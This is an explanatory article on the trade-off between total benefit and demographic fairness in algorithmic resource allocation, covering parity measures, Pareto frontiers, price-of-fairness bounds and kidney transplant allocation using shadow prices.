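# Aggregate performance and demographic fairness in algorithmic resource allocation: whether fairness must cost effectiveness

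## Totals, groups and the meaning of a trade-off

Algorithmic resource allocation uses a computed rule to decide who gets something when there is not enough for everyone. Transplant networks use such rules to allocate kidneys, and cities use them to allocate housing. Governments use them to allocate vaccines and inspections and to decide where refugees settle. Designers usually choose one main metric for the rule to maximise, such as the number of lives saved or people who stay housed. Because this metric is a total across everyone, it can be high while one race, sex or age group does badly, which many people think is wrong in itself. Designers can respond by also requiring the rule to be fair between groups. Researchers have used both proofs and records from working programmes to study whether this requirement must lower the main metric, and by how much. Their answers range from a large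 loss to no loss, and in a few cases a gain.

### The allocation problem

An allocation problem consists of some people, a limited resource and a predicted benefit for each person. In housing, the benefit might be the rise in a person's chance of having a home a year from now if they get a place. Write $b_i$ for the benefit to person $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if that person gets a place and 0 if not. With $c$ places, the task is to

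$$\text{maximise } \sum_i b_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i \le c.$$

When all the places are alike, the unconstrained strategy ranks everyone by predicted benefit and goes down the list until the places run out. It maximises the main metric within the available resources, with no fairness requirement. A fair strategy also pursues the main metric, but subject to, or weighed against, a stated measure of fairness between groups. Many real systems offer several services, each with its own capacity, and a person may gain a lot from one and little from another. A single ranking is then not enough, and a computer has to compare whole assignments of people to services.

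Total benefit is calculated without regard to group membership, so maximising it can turn a small difference in benefit between groups into a very large difference in who gets a place. If each member of one group would gain 0.51 from a place and each member of another 0.50, and there are only enough places for the first group, the second gets nothing. Groups can also fare differently when their average benefits are equal. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) simulated 3,000 applicants for three services with 1,000 places each. The two groups were the same size and had the same average benefit from every service, but benefits varied more from person to person in one of them. Maximising the total gave 65% of the more varied group the service that was best for them, against 46% of the other group, because the more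 varied group had more people at the extremes, where individual gains are largest.

### Three measures on one example

Three meanings of "fair between groups" recur in studies of allocation. Allocation parity holds when groups receive the resource at equal rates. Outcome parity holds when groups reach the good outcome at equal rates, regardless of who received the resource. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines both, under slightly different names. Recall parity holds when the rule selects an equal share of the people who need help in each group. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally as "equality of opportunity", its usual name in machine learning.

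In an invented example, a city has 20 supported housing places and 100 people at risk of losing their homes, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. Thirty people in A and 20 in B would keep their homes without help. The other 20 in A and 30 in B need a place and will lose their homes without one. A place works for a person in need with probability 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, perhaps because fewer landlords accept tenants from B. A place changes nothing for someone who does not need it.

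| Allocation | Share of group with a place (A / B) | Share of those in need with a place (A / B) | Share with a home after a year (A / B) | Expected total with a home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 to people in need in A | 40% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 92% / 40% | 66 |
| 10 to people in need in each group | 20% / 20% | 50% / 33% | 76% / 50% | 63 |
| 8 to people in need in A, 12 in B | 16% / 24% | 40% / 40% | 73% / 52% | 62.4 |
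| All 20 to people in need in B | 0% / 40% | 0% / 67% | 60% / 60% | 60 |
| Lottery among all 100 (average) | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 66% / 46% | 56.2 |

The unconstrained strategy, in the top row, fails every measure. Giving each group ten places achieves allocation parity, but B has more people in need, so a smaller share of them get help and recall parity fails. Recall parity requires eight places for A and twelve for B, which breaks allocation parity. Outcome parity requires the city to give every place to B, the reverse of the unconstrained strategy. The lottery achieves both allocation parity and recall parity, but only by giving half of its places to people who would have been fine without them.

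The second row matches a real case in Los Angeles County, which had over 69,000 homeless people and around 30,000 permanent housing units in 2022. Jo and colleagues recount that a committee of the county's homeless services authority reported in 2018 that Black people seemed to get housing resources at the same rate as white people, but returned to homelessness more often than any other racial or ethnic group. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in job training, where a programme can admit two groups equally but members of one group find fewer jobs because they have worse transport, more caring duties or less money to fall back on.

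### Why the measures conflict

Jo and colleagues prove that allocation parity and outcome parity hold together only in exceptional circumstances. Let $r$ be the share of all people who get a place, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ the average gain from a place in each group, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ the share of each group that would reach the good outcome with no help. Both parities hold only if

$$r\,(\tau_B - \tau_A) = y_A - y_B.$$

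The group that starts behind has to gain more from each place, by exactly enough to close the initial gap. In the invented city, $r$ is 0.2 and the initial gap is 0.6 minus 0.4, also 0.2. A place would have to raise a person's chances by 1.0 more in B than in A, which means it would always work in B and never in A. (The formula uses each group's average gain. For a rule that selects the people who gain most, it should use the average gain among those selected, and the conclusion for the city is the same.) A policymaker controls neither the initial gap nor the gains, so in most settings no rule will satisfy the equation.

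Los Angeles ranked people by a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Jo and colleagues show that treating people with the same score equally usually leaves outcomes unequal too, even when the score is perfectly accurate, because a score of someone's risk without help does not measure how much a place would help them. A rule that uses group membership can equalise outcomes if there are enough places and they do enough for the group that starts behind. Anti-discrimination rules often forbid using group membership this way, and a shortage of places can make equal outcomes impossible. With 19 places instead of 20, no allocation in the invented city would equalise outcomes.

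Fairness measures that sound almost identical can also conflict. Mashiat and colleagues compare improvement, which is how much better a household does than it would with the service that suits it worst, and regret, which is how much worse it does than it would with the service that suits it best. For any household, the two add up to a fixed amount, the difference between its outcomes with its best and worst services. If that difference is larger on average in one group than in another, no allocation can equalise both improvement and regret between the groups, whatever the service capacities are.

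They then checked this against records of 3,375 homeless households in one metropolitan area, using a statistical model's estimates of each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system under three services. The gap between a household's best and worst service averaged 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 points for households with children. The caseworkers' actual assignments favoured households without children by 1.3 points when judged by improvement, but households with children by 1.6 points when judged by regret. These two figures add up to 2.9 points, close to the 3-point difference between the average gaps, as the proof implies.

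These conflicts arise from differences between groups, but their severity depends heavily on scarcity. If the invented city had 50 places, everyone in need would get one, so the same allocation would maximise the total and achieve recall parity. Outcomes would still differ, at 92% in A and 70% in B. Bian and colleagues found the effect of scarcity by accident while studying 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme. At first, the best rule they could find admitted everybody, which treats men and women identically. The best rule began to treat the sexes differently only after they capped admissions at 179, the number the programme had actually admitted.

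### The Pareto frontier

*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) sets out the basic ideas of multi-objective optimisation, the branch of mathematics for choices with more than one goal. These ideas apply directly to allocation. An analyst first scores every available strategy on both objectives, here the total with a home and the gap between the two groups' outcomes. The analyst then removes each dominated strategy, meaning one for which some other strategy is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The remaining strategies form the Pareto frontier, where the only way to improve one objective is to give up some of the other.

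The lottery can be ruled out because a city could house more people and be fairer by this measure if it gave seven places to people in need in A and thirteen to people in need in B. That split gives a total of 62.1 and a gap of about 18 points, compared with 56.2 and about 20 points for the lottery. This leaves the 21 ways to split the places between people in need in A and B. Each place moved from A to B lowers the expected total by 0.3 homes and narrows the gap by 2.6 points, so the frontier is a straight line from a total of 66 with a gap of 52 points to a total of 60 with no gap.

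A frontier depends on how fairness is measured. If the city cared about allocation parity instead, giving all 20 places to B would be a dominated strategy, since giving each group ten produces a higher total and equal rates. The measure also affects how steep the trade-off is. In a lending example from Gupta and colleagues, based on a German credit dataset, a lender that aimed to do as well as possible by the worse-off group could keep about 98% of its maximum profit, but removing the gap between groups left it with less than 75%.

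There are two usual ways to trace a frontier when the strategies are too many to list. The constraint method maximises the total subject to a limit on unfairness, and then tightens the limit step by step. In the invented city a limit of 52 points changes nothing, a limit of 26 points produces the ten-ten split, and a limit of zero sends every place to B. The weighted-sum method maximises a single score,

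$$\text{total} - w \times \text{gap},$$

and repeats the calculation with different values of the weight $w$, which sets how many homes a one-point reduction in the gap is worth.

The weighted sum is convenient, and any strategy it selects with a positive weight is on the frontier, but it can miss much of the frontier. In the invented city, giving everything to A scores best when $w$ is below about 0.115, and giving everything to B scores best when $w$ is above that. The ten-ten split is at best tied, at one exact weight. Now suppose that serving both groups requires two offices, and that the extra expense means one fewer home. The ten-ten split's total falls to 62. It is still on the frontier, because no other strategy has both a total that high and a gap that small, but it no longer has the best score at any weight. The frontier is now not convex, meaning that it has a dent, and Emmerich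 and Deutz show that a weighted sum tends to return only the extremes of such frontiers.

This limitation matters when reading studies because many fairness methods are weighted sums underneath. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) makes that point about methods for training fair classifiers, which can be expected to have the same limitation. A researcher who varies the weight and finds only efficient but unfair results, or fair but inefficient ones, may have missed a reasonable compromise in between. The constraint method can find it, and so can the score Bian and colleagues use, which takes the larger of the two weighted shortfalls instead of their sum.

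Randomising is another way to deal with a dent in the frontier. Tossing a coin to choose between "everything to A" and "everything to B" gives an expected total of 63 and a 26-point gap in people's chances, which is better than the two-office split. Gupta and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, randomised rules improve the frontier exactly where the frontier for fixed rules has the wrong curvature. People may not accept a coin toss, though, since one group still ends up with all the places.

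### The price of fairness

A frontier is a whole curve, and it is often handy to have one number for the loss at a chosen point on it. The standard one is the price of fairness, the share of the best achievable total that is lost when the fair strategy replaces the unconstrained one:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{best total} - \text{fair total}}{\text{best total}}.$$

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) works out how large the loss can be in the worst case and traces the measure to a 2011 paper. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) still uses the measure. In the invented city, with a single office, the best total is 66 and the total under allocation parity is 63, so the price of fairness is 3/66, or about 4.5%.

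To calculate the price of fairness, the fair total has to come from the best strategy that meets the requirement. The lottery also meets allocation parity, and using its total of 56.2 would give a price of about 15%, but most of that loss comes from wasted places, not fairness. The price also depends on the denominator. Of the 66 people with a home under the unconstrained strategy, 50 would have kept it without the programme. If the denominator includes only the 16 homes that the programme saves, the same loss of three homes gives a price of 19%.

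## Whether a fairness constraint must lower the total

A price of fairness below zero would mean that the fair strategy reached a higher total than the strategy built to maximise that total. A short argument seems to rule this out. Let $S$ be the set of all strategies a city could adopt with the places it has, let $F$ be the ones that also meet the fairness requirement, and let $T(s)$ be the total under strategy $s$. Every member of $F$ is also a member of $S$, so

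$$\max_{s \in F} T(s) \le \max_{s \in S} T(s).$$

A fairness constraint can only remove options, so the best total with the constraint cannot exceed the best total without it. *Effect of Resources on the Efficiency-Fairness Tradeoff for Allocation Problems* (Singh, Kanich and Kash, 2026) defines the price of fairness as the ratio of the best total without the constraint to the best total with it. This price is never below 1, and a price of 1 means that fairness does not lower the total.

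### Four premises

The argument is valid, but it applies only to comparisons that meet four conditions, and many real comparisons do not meet all of them.

Both strategies must come from the same policy class, which is the set of decision rules open to the designer given the information a rule may use. In the invented city of the previous section, 20 people in group A and 30 in group B need one of 20 places, and a place works with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. If the city bars its unconstrained rule from using group membership, the rule can do no better than draw lots among the 50 people in need, which on average gives 8 places to A and 12 to B and leaves 62.4 people with a home. A fair rule that uses group membership to give each group 10 places leaves 63. The fair rule does better because it uses information that the unconstrained rule may not, which also means it is not in $S$.

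The comparison must also use the same metric for both strategies. If each home saved in A prevents 30 nights in a shelter and each home saved in B prevents 90, then giving all the places to A saves the most homes (16) but prevents only 480 nights. The ten-ten split saves 13 homes and prevents 690 nights. An evaluator who counts nights will rate the fair strategy higher, even though the unconstrained strategy did what it was designed to do.

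The designer must have found the unconstrained optimum. Large problems often defeat exact methods, and an approximate search can stop short of the optimum. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) compared their own method with PF-SMG, an existing algorithm that searches for compromises between accuracy and equal selection rates. Both were used to predict from US census data whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. PF-SMG fell short even at the end of the range of compromises where only accuracy counts, because it blurred a cut-off that should have been sharp. A better search could find a fair strategy that outperforms an "unconstrained" strategy like that one.

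Finally, the argument guarantees only that a fairness constraint can't raise the predicted total. The constraint can still raise the actual total if the predictions are wrong. The city gives every place to A because it expects places in B to work half the time. If they work 90% of the time instead, the unconstrained strategy still leaves 66 people with a home, but the ten-ten split leaves 67.

Several of the cases in later sections break one of these premises.

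### When the cost is zero

Even if all four premises hold, the two totals can still be equal, which happens whenever at least one optimal strategy meets the fairness requirement.

A fairness constraint is binding if the unconstrained strategy would break it. A constraint that isn't binding changes nothing, so it can't lower the total. A binding constraint can also leave the total unchanged if several strategies tie for the best result. If a place worked with probability 0.8 in both groups, every way of giving the 20 places to people in need would save 16 homes on average. An algorithm that maximises the total might well give all 20 to group A, which would look very unfair. Requiring recall parity would change the split to eight and twelve without reducing the expected number of homes saved.

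Exact ties are rare when a model predicts benefits to many decimal places, but coarse scores create many of them. A score with 18 possible values, like the one Los Angeles used for housing, gives thousands of people the same rank if tens of thousands apply. The city can choose among them on any basis without lowering the total, as measured by the score.

In some families of problems, a fairness constraint never lowers the total. For example, when a fixed sum of money is divided among people who all get the same benefit from each pound, every division that leaves nothing over has the same total. In *The Price of Fairness*, which introduced the measure of that name, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) cite a more general result, that all Pareto-optimal allocations have the same total when the achievable utilities form a polymatroid. They consider this condition perhaps too narrow to matter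 in practice. They also cite a facility location problem in which fairness does not lower the total.

### How large the loss can be

The price of fairness cannot be below zero, and Bertsimas and colleagues worked out upper limits on it. In their model, a central decision maker divides scarce resources among $n$ players. Each player gets a utility, a number for how well it does, and the main metric is the sum of the utilities. The researchers studied two notions of fairness.

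Max-min fairness raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. If some parties could gain more than others at best, it compares their utilities as shares of those maxima. Proportional fairness looks at percentage changes. An allocation with utilities $u^*_1, \dots, u^*_n$ is proportionally fair if switching to any other feasible allocation $u$ would bring no net percentage gain:

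$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{u_j - u^*_j}{u^*_j} \le 0.$$

Under the assumptions below, this is also the allocation that maximises the product of the utilities.

Max-min fairness can lower the total when proportional fairness does not. For example, two clinics have 150 patients each and share 300 doses of a medicine. Patients at the first clinic need one dose and patients at the second need two, so either clinic could treat all its patients with the whole stock. The largest total is 225 patients, reached by treating all 150 at the first clinic and using the remaining 150 doses for 75 at the second. Under max-min fairness, each clinic treats 100 patients, and the total falls by 11.1% to 200. Under proportional fairness, the total stays at 225, because a move is justified only if the percentage gains exceed the percentage losses, and moving to 100 patients at each clinic would cut the first clinic's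 number by a third and raise the second's by a third.

The upper limits rest on three assumptions. The set of achievable utilities has to be compact, which rules out unlimited gains. It has to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. And every party must have the same maximum, as the clinics do. Under these assumptions the price of fairness is at most

$$1 - \frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n} \ \text{ for proportional fairness, and } \ 1 - \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2} \ \text{ for max-min fairness.}$$

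For two parties, the first formula gives 8.6% and the second gives $1 - 8/9$, or 11.1%, so the clinics are a worst case for the second formula. For ten parties, they give 46.8% and 66.9%.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* improves on the first formula, which is exact only when $n$ is a square number. For two parties, the true worst case under proportional fairness is $(2-\sqrt{3})/4$, or 6.7%. The clinics would reach this worst case if each patient at the first clinic needed about 1.46 doses instead of one. For ten parties, the improvement is negligible. The max-min formula was already exact.

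| Number of parties | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, tighter bound | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

The losses grow with the number of parties because a larger group can include more parties that take a lot of resources to serve. Bertsimas and colleagues illustrate this with a communication network. Their five-user example has three links in a line, each with a capacity of 1. Three users need one link each, and the other two need all three links. Giving each link to its single-link user produces a total rate of 3. Max-min fairness gives all five users a rate of one third, for a total of 5/3, which is 44.4% lower.

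Without convexity, there is no useful limit on how much a fairness constraint can lower the total. Suppose a resource is worth 1 to whichever of two parties gets all of it, but only 0.01 to each if they split it. Max-min fairness requires splitting it, which lowers the total from 1 to 0.02, a loss of 98%. Tossing a coin for the whole resource would give each party an expected 0.5 and lose nothing, so the loss depends on ruling out randomisation.

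Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis later generalised the result in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012). They use a family of objectives with one adjustable number, $\alpha$, for how much the decision maker dislikes inequality. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the plain total, $\alpha = 1$ gives proportional fairness, and max-min fairness is the limit as $\alpha$ grows. In the worst case, the share of the total that remains shrinks with the number of parties, $n$, roughly as $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. A higher $\alpha$ therefore risks losing more of the total, though it also protects the worst-off party better.

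### Whether demographic groups fit the model

Bertsimas and colleagues had in mind parties such as airlines competing for landing slots. Unlike an airline, a demographic group has no interests of its own and no single balance sheet, but one can still treat it as a party by adding up its members' benefits. The 2012 paper discusses parties in general, and mentions groups of kidney patients who might lose out under a rule that maximises life years.

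The limits depend heavily on who counts as a party. For proportional fairness, the limit is 6.7% with two groups, but 81% if each of the 100 people at risk in the invented city is a party. Fairness between two groups is much less demanding than fairness between 100 individuals because the decision maker can still pick whoever benefits most within each group.

The assumption of equal maxima is a bigger problem. Researchers can rescale utilities to make the maxima equal when the numbers only express preferences, but *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* points out that this fails when the numbers measure a real quantity, such as life years. Homes saved are also a real quantity. Twenty places could save at most 16 homes in A or 10 in B. Both notions of fairness lead to the ten-ten split, which loses 18.75% of the homes that could be saved. That is well above the limits for two parties with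 equal maxima. For maxima of 16 and 10, the *Tight Bounds* formula gives a limit of about 18.8% for proportional fairness, so the loss in the invented city is almost as large as it can be. The limits rise as the maxima become more unequal. If one party can gain twice as much as the other, the limit is 25%.

These results also don't cover the parity requirements that are common in work on algorithms. In the invented city, requiring outcome parity reduces the number of homes saved by 37.5%. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) examines decisions that combine prediction with a capacity limit, and finds that the ratio of the total without a fairness constraint to the total with one can be arbitrarily large under some definitions of fairness. The ratio is bounded for an adapted form of proportional fairness and for a variant of equal opportunity (recall parity).

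The bounds apply to two demographic groups if the fairness requirement is one of the two the theorems cover and the analyst uses the version for unequal maxima. But they describe the worst case over every possible problem of a given size, so they are a poor guide to any one problem. In a real programme, the fairness constraint can reduce the total by any amount from zero up to the bound.

### What sets the cost in a given problem

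When all places are alike, the loss has a simple form. Each place that moves goes from someone the unconstrained strategy would have chosen to someone it would have passed over, and the total falls by the difference in their benefits. If $m$ places move,

$$\text{loss} = m \times (\text{average benefit of those who lose a place} - \text{average benefit of those who gain one}).$$

In the invented city the difference is always 0.3, so the loss in the total depends only on how many places move. Allocation parity moves 10 places, recall parity 12 and outcome parity 20.

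In practice, benefits vary within groups, so small adjustments lower the total very little. The first place to move should go from the person in one group who only just got in to the person in the other who only just missed out, because their benefits are almost the same. Suppose the people just above the line in A have benefits of 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and so on, and those just below it in B have 0.49, 0.48, 0.47 and so on. The first move lowers the total by 0.02, the second by 0.04 and the tenth by 0.20. Ten moves lower it by 1.1 altogether and five by only 0.3, so halving the number of moves avoids almost three quarters of the loss.

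A fairness requirement therefore lowers the total substantially when it reassigns many places, or when the two groups' benefits are far apart around the cut-off. It lowers the total only slightly when the unconstrained strategy is already close to parity, or when many people in the disadvantaged group were close to getting a place. An analyst can learn little from the average difference in benefit between the groups alone, because the effect on the total depends on the people near the cut-off.

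### How scarcity changes the trade-off

The number of places affects both parts of the formula. In *Resource-constrained Fairness*, Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) find that the level of resources significantly affects how much performance is lost by imposing fairness, and that earlier evaluations did not account for this. They add that most existing tools for fair machine learning do not let the user specify a resource limit.

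Singh and colleagues use two simple models to show that adding resources can either shrink or increase the loss in total utility from a fairness constraint. In the first, which they call need-based, each unit of a resource adds 2 to group 1's utility or 1 to group 2's, however many units the group already has. Giving everything to group 1 produces the largest total, while the fair allocation gives group 2 twice as many units as group 1 so that both have equal utility. With two units to divide, the totals are 4 and 2.67, a loss of 1.33. With ten units, the totals are 20 and 13.33, and the loss grows to 6.67.

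In the second model, which they call outcome-based, returns diminish. Each group has a fixed set of jobs, and more resources finish them sooner, as with snowploughs clearing streets. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the amounts the groups receive, their utilities are

$$u_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{2r_1}, \qquad u_2 = 1 - \frac{1}{r_2}.$$

Now even the unconstrained strategy serves both groups, because the first snowplough in a district does far more good than the fifth. The fair allocation loses about 7.9% of the highest possible total with two snowploughs and about 0.5% with ten, when all the streets are nearly clear under either allocation.

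The first model also shows a weakness of the price of fairness as a measure. The loss grew fivefold, but the price stayed at one third because the best total grew at the same rate. Singh and colleagues warn that a ratio can hide the effect of resources in this way. Ratios that measure unfairness can have the same problem. If the time between street cleanings falls from two days to six hours in one district and from one day to three hours in another, the gap shrinks from 24 hours to three, but the ratio stays at two to one and does not reflect the improvement.

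The researchers tested the outcome-based pattern on more than 18,000 restaurant inspections in Chicago from 2011 to 2014. The city had built a model to predict which restaurants had critical violations, so that inspectors could visit them first. In a two-month trial on past data, this found violations seven days earlier on average. But the predictions depended partly on which inspectors were strict, so strict inspectors' visits were scheduled earlier. Those inspectors tended to work in certain parts of the city, so restaurants elsewhere were inspected later. The researchers compared this schedule with one adapted from an earlier method that ignored the inspector's identity. They varied the number of inspectors from 2 to 35 and measured how long violations went undetected in each of nine regions. As the number of inspectors rose, the trade-off between the two schedules narrowed, as the outcome-based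 model predicts. The test is only approximate, because the two schedules stand in for the ends of the frontier and neither is a calculated optimum. Even under the "fair" schedule, detection times still differed between regions.

When the policy class is very narrow, scarcity can instead stop a fairness weight from having any effect. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies systems that give everyone a risk score and help all those above a single cut-off for all groups. Its method chooses the cut-off by weighing missed cases, wasted help and the difference in recall between groups, but raises it if too many people would qualify. The study ran 9,000 configurations on data about income, reoffending and diabetes. The capacity limit set the cut-off in 98.7% of configurations when there was enough capacity to help 10% of people, in 80.8% at 25%, and in 42.1% at 40%. Whenever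 the limit sets the cut-off, putting more weight on fairness neither lowers the total nor improves fairness, because the system's only decision is how many people to help, and the limit has already fixed that number.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

A wider policy class lets the designer choose who gets help as well as how many do. If the requirement is allocation parity, the best fair strategy gives each group its share of the places and fills them with the people in that group who have the highest predicted benefit. This means using a separate cut-off for each group.

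Wilms and Heitz prove that the same form holds for a much wider range of fairness measures. They consider yes-or-no decisions about people when the outcome is uncertain, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient has a disease. The decision maker knows each person's probability of a "success" (repaying, or having the disease) and wants to maximise a total that depends on the decisions and the outcomes. Fairness can be measured by any single score calculated from the average benefit to each group. Every strategy on the Pareto frontier then applies one cut-off per group to the probability of success.

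The proof shows that any rule that is not a cut-off within a group can be improved. The decision maker can always slightly adjust the selection chances of people at two different probabilities in that group, so that the total rises while the group's average benefit stays the same. The fairness score depends only on the group averages, so it does not change, which means the original rule was not on the frontier. In practice, an auditor can locate the frontier from the spread of probabilities within each group, without knowing how the system makes its predictions.

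Under allocation parity and recall parity, the best strategy selects the people above the cut-off in each group. Under some other fairness measures, it selects the people below the cut-off in one of the groups. Wilms and Heitz give a medical example with two simulated groups. A treatment saves patients who have a disease but has severe side effects for those who do not. Patients gain 1 from treatment if they are ill and lose 1 if they are not, so they benefit on average only if their chance of being ill is above one half. The decision maker gains 1 for each ill patient treated and loses only 0.5 for each healthy one. Without a fairness requirement, the decision maker treats everyone whose chance of being ill is at least one third.

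The fairness score was the gap in average patient benefit between the two groups. The researchers tested four million combinations of cut-offs. When a gap above 0.18 was acceptable, the best strategies treated the patients most likely to be ill in both groups. To get below 0.18, the best strategies treated the patients most likely to be ill in one group and those *least* likely to be ill in the other. At 0.18, the decision maker treats everybody in the second group, including people who are almost certainly healthy. Below 0.18, it starts to withhold treatment from those in that group who are most likely to be ill. Both steps lower the second group's average benefit, so much of the equality comes from making the better-off group worse off. Ordinary cut-offs in both groups could also close the gap completely, but they would leave the decision maker significantly worse off than the best strategies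 do.

For measures based on a group's overall average benefit, this reversal is possible only if the decision helps some people and harms others, depending on their result, so a housing place that does nothing for people who do not need it would not qualify. The reversal can also occur when the constraint requires selected people to succeed at equal rates in each group. The theorem covers one fairness score at a time. Its model has no fixed number of places, so the theorem does not apply directly to a programme with a hard capacity limit.

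Removing group membership from the data does not necessarily prevent an algorithm from applying separate cut-offs to different groups. In the census experiment, PF-SMG had no access to the protected attribute. When Wilms and Heitz reconstructed its decisions at a point on the frontier with a smaller gap in selection rates, they found a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other, both somewhat blurred. The remaining data contained enough information about group membership for the algorithm to treat the groups differently.

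## Deceased-donor kidneys: fairness constraints with a large cost

In simulations, giving each deceased donor's kidney to the patient who would gain the most from it adds substantially to recipients' years of life, but leaves very few kidneys for patients over 60. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any time, and the vast majority need a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Patients who do not get one can stay on dialysis, which filters the blood in place of the kidneys, but on average they die sooner than patients who get a transplant.

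### How a points system ranks patients

When a donor's kidneys become available, the organisation that recovers them enters their details into a national matching system, which lists compatible patients in order of priority. The hospital treating the first patient must quickly accept or decline, and a declined kidney moves to the next patient on the list. In a points system, the order comes from a score,

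$$\text{score}(p,o) = w_1 f_1(p,o) + w_2 f_2(p,o) + \dots$$

Here $p$ is the patient and $o$ is the organ. Each $f$ is a criterion, such as years of waiting or closeness of the tissue match, and each $w$ is its weight.

The weights can matter as much as the criteria. In an example from *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2024), a patient who is not the most urgent ranks first because they earn more points for being a child and for being close to the donor. A larger weight on urgency might have reversed the order.

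One possible criterion is life years from transplant (LYFT), which is a patient's predicted survival with a particular kidney minus their predicted survival on dialysis. The usual version counts a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant, so someone who would live 16 years with the kidney or 10 years on dialysis has a LYFT of 16 minus 8, or 8 years. LYFT does not measure urgency, so a very sick patient can score low if a transplant would add little to their life.

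### From shadow prices to points

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, who derived the worst-case bounds in the previous section, also developed a method for choosing the weights (*Fairness, Efficiency, and Flexibility in Organ Allocation for Kidney Transplantation*, 2013). The designer decides which criteria may earn points and which fairness constraints the system must meet. The method then finds weights that come close to maximising life years within those constraints.

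It starts with past data, where all the patients and kidneys are already known. Let $g_{po}$ be the life years that patient $p$ would gain from kidney $o$, and let $x_{po}$ be 1 if that patient gets that kidney and 0 if not. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{p,o} g_{po}\, x_{po} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{p \in G} \sum_o x_{po} \ge m_G \ \text{ for each group } G,$$

with at most one patient per kidney and one kidney per patient. The number $m_G$ is a floor, the fewest kidneys that group $G$ may receive. A designer can set floors by age, race, blood type and time on dialysis all at once, and each patient then counts towards several of them.

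Solving this problem also gives a shadow price for each floor, the number of life years the total would gain if the floor were one kidney lower. Suppose 100 identical kidneys are available for a large group of younger patients and a large group of older ones. Ranked by benefit, the first younger patient would gain 12 years, and each one after that would gain 0.05 years less than the one before. Gains in the older group start at 8 years and fall at the same rate. The unconstrained strategy gives 90 kidneys to younger patients and 10 to older ones, and the last patient chosen in each group gains about 7.5 years.

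If at least 30 kidneys must go to older patients, the last younger patient chosen gains about 8.5 life years and the last older patient about 6.5. Lowering this floor by one kidney would therefore add about 2 life years to the total, which is the floor's shadow price. The same number can be used as a bonus in a points system. If every older patient gets 2 points on top of their life years, the last patient chosen in each group scores 8.5, and a single ranked list gives exactly 30 kidneys to older patients. The floor lowers the total by 20 life years out of 955, or about 2%.

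With several floors, a patient's bonus is the sum of the shadow prices for all the groups they belong to. A floor that is not binding adds nothing to the bonus because its shadow price is zero. When kidneys differ in quality, the exact solution also subtracts a shadow price specific to each patient, because someone who takes this kidney cannot take a better one later.

The last step turns these values into a formula that can rank patients who were not in the past data, using only the criteria that the designer allowed. Linear regression finds the weights that bring the score as close as possible to the life years plus bonuses. If the formula gives no points for age, for instance, points for years on dialysis might supply some of the bonus that older patients need. Because the match is not perfect, the method maximises life years only approximately.

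Researchers who study where to place refugees use shadow prices for groups in a similar way.

### A better formula and looser constraints

Bertsimas and colleagues applied the method to a points system that US policymakers had recently proposed. They kept the proposal's form, criteria and fairness constraints, and changed only how the points were calculated. They tested both systems with the same statistical tools, simulator and data that the policymakers used. The redesigned system produced 8% more life years from transplants.

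This gain shows that the proposal was inside the Pareto frontier, since another system of the same form met the same fairness constraints and had a higher total. The true frontier may be even further out, because the new weights are only approximately optimal. The gain doesn't measure the cost of fairness, because both systems were under the same constraints.

When the researchers relaxed some of the fairness constraints and designed new systems with the same method, the increase in life years could be as high as 30%. This is a move along the frontier, and it shows that even a well-designed system has to give up life years to meet the constraints.

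The price of fairness depends on which system the 30% gain is measured against. If the proposal produces 100 life years and the redesigned system 108, a relaxed system that is 30% better than the proposal produces 130. The price of fairness is then 22/130, or about 17%. If the relaxed system is instead 30% better than the redesigned one, the price is about 23%. Both figures are large, but they apply to the most favourable relaxation the researchers report, and smaller relaxations would gain less.

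Without the redesigned system for comparison, an analyst could easily misjudge how many life years the fairness constraints lose. Comparing the proposal with a relaxed system that produces 130 life years would suggest that the constraints lose 30, but 8 of those could be gained with the constraints in place. Conversely, a reformer who made the proposal a little fairer and chose better weights at the same time might see the total rise and wrongly conclude that the added fairness had not reduced it.

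Both results rely on predicted survival. The designers chose the weights to maximise LYFT and then judged the systems by LYFT, so an error in the survival predictions could inflate the gains from both redesign and relaxation.

### Which patients the constraints protect

Relaxing a floor moves kidneys towards the patients who would gain the most life years and away from groups whose members would gain fewer. Older patients are the clearest example, because they have fewer years left even with an excellent kidney.

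Ranking by life years alone can also disadvantage patients who have spent a long time on dialysis. In July 2025, the kidney committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which develops US allocation policy, discussed research showing that OPTN candidates with more time on dialysis had progressively worse survival after a transplant. If their expected gain shrinks as they wait, this ranking can move them down the list, whereas points for waiting time move them up.

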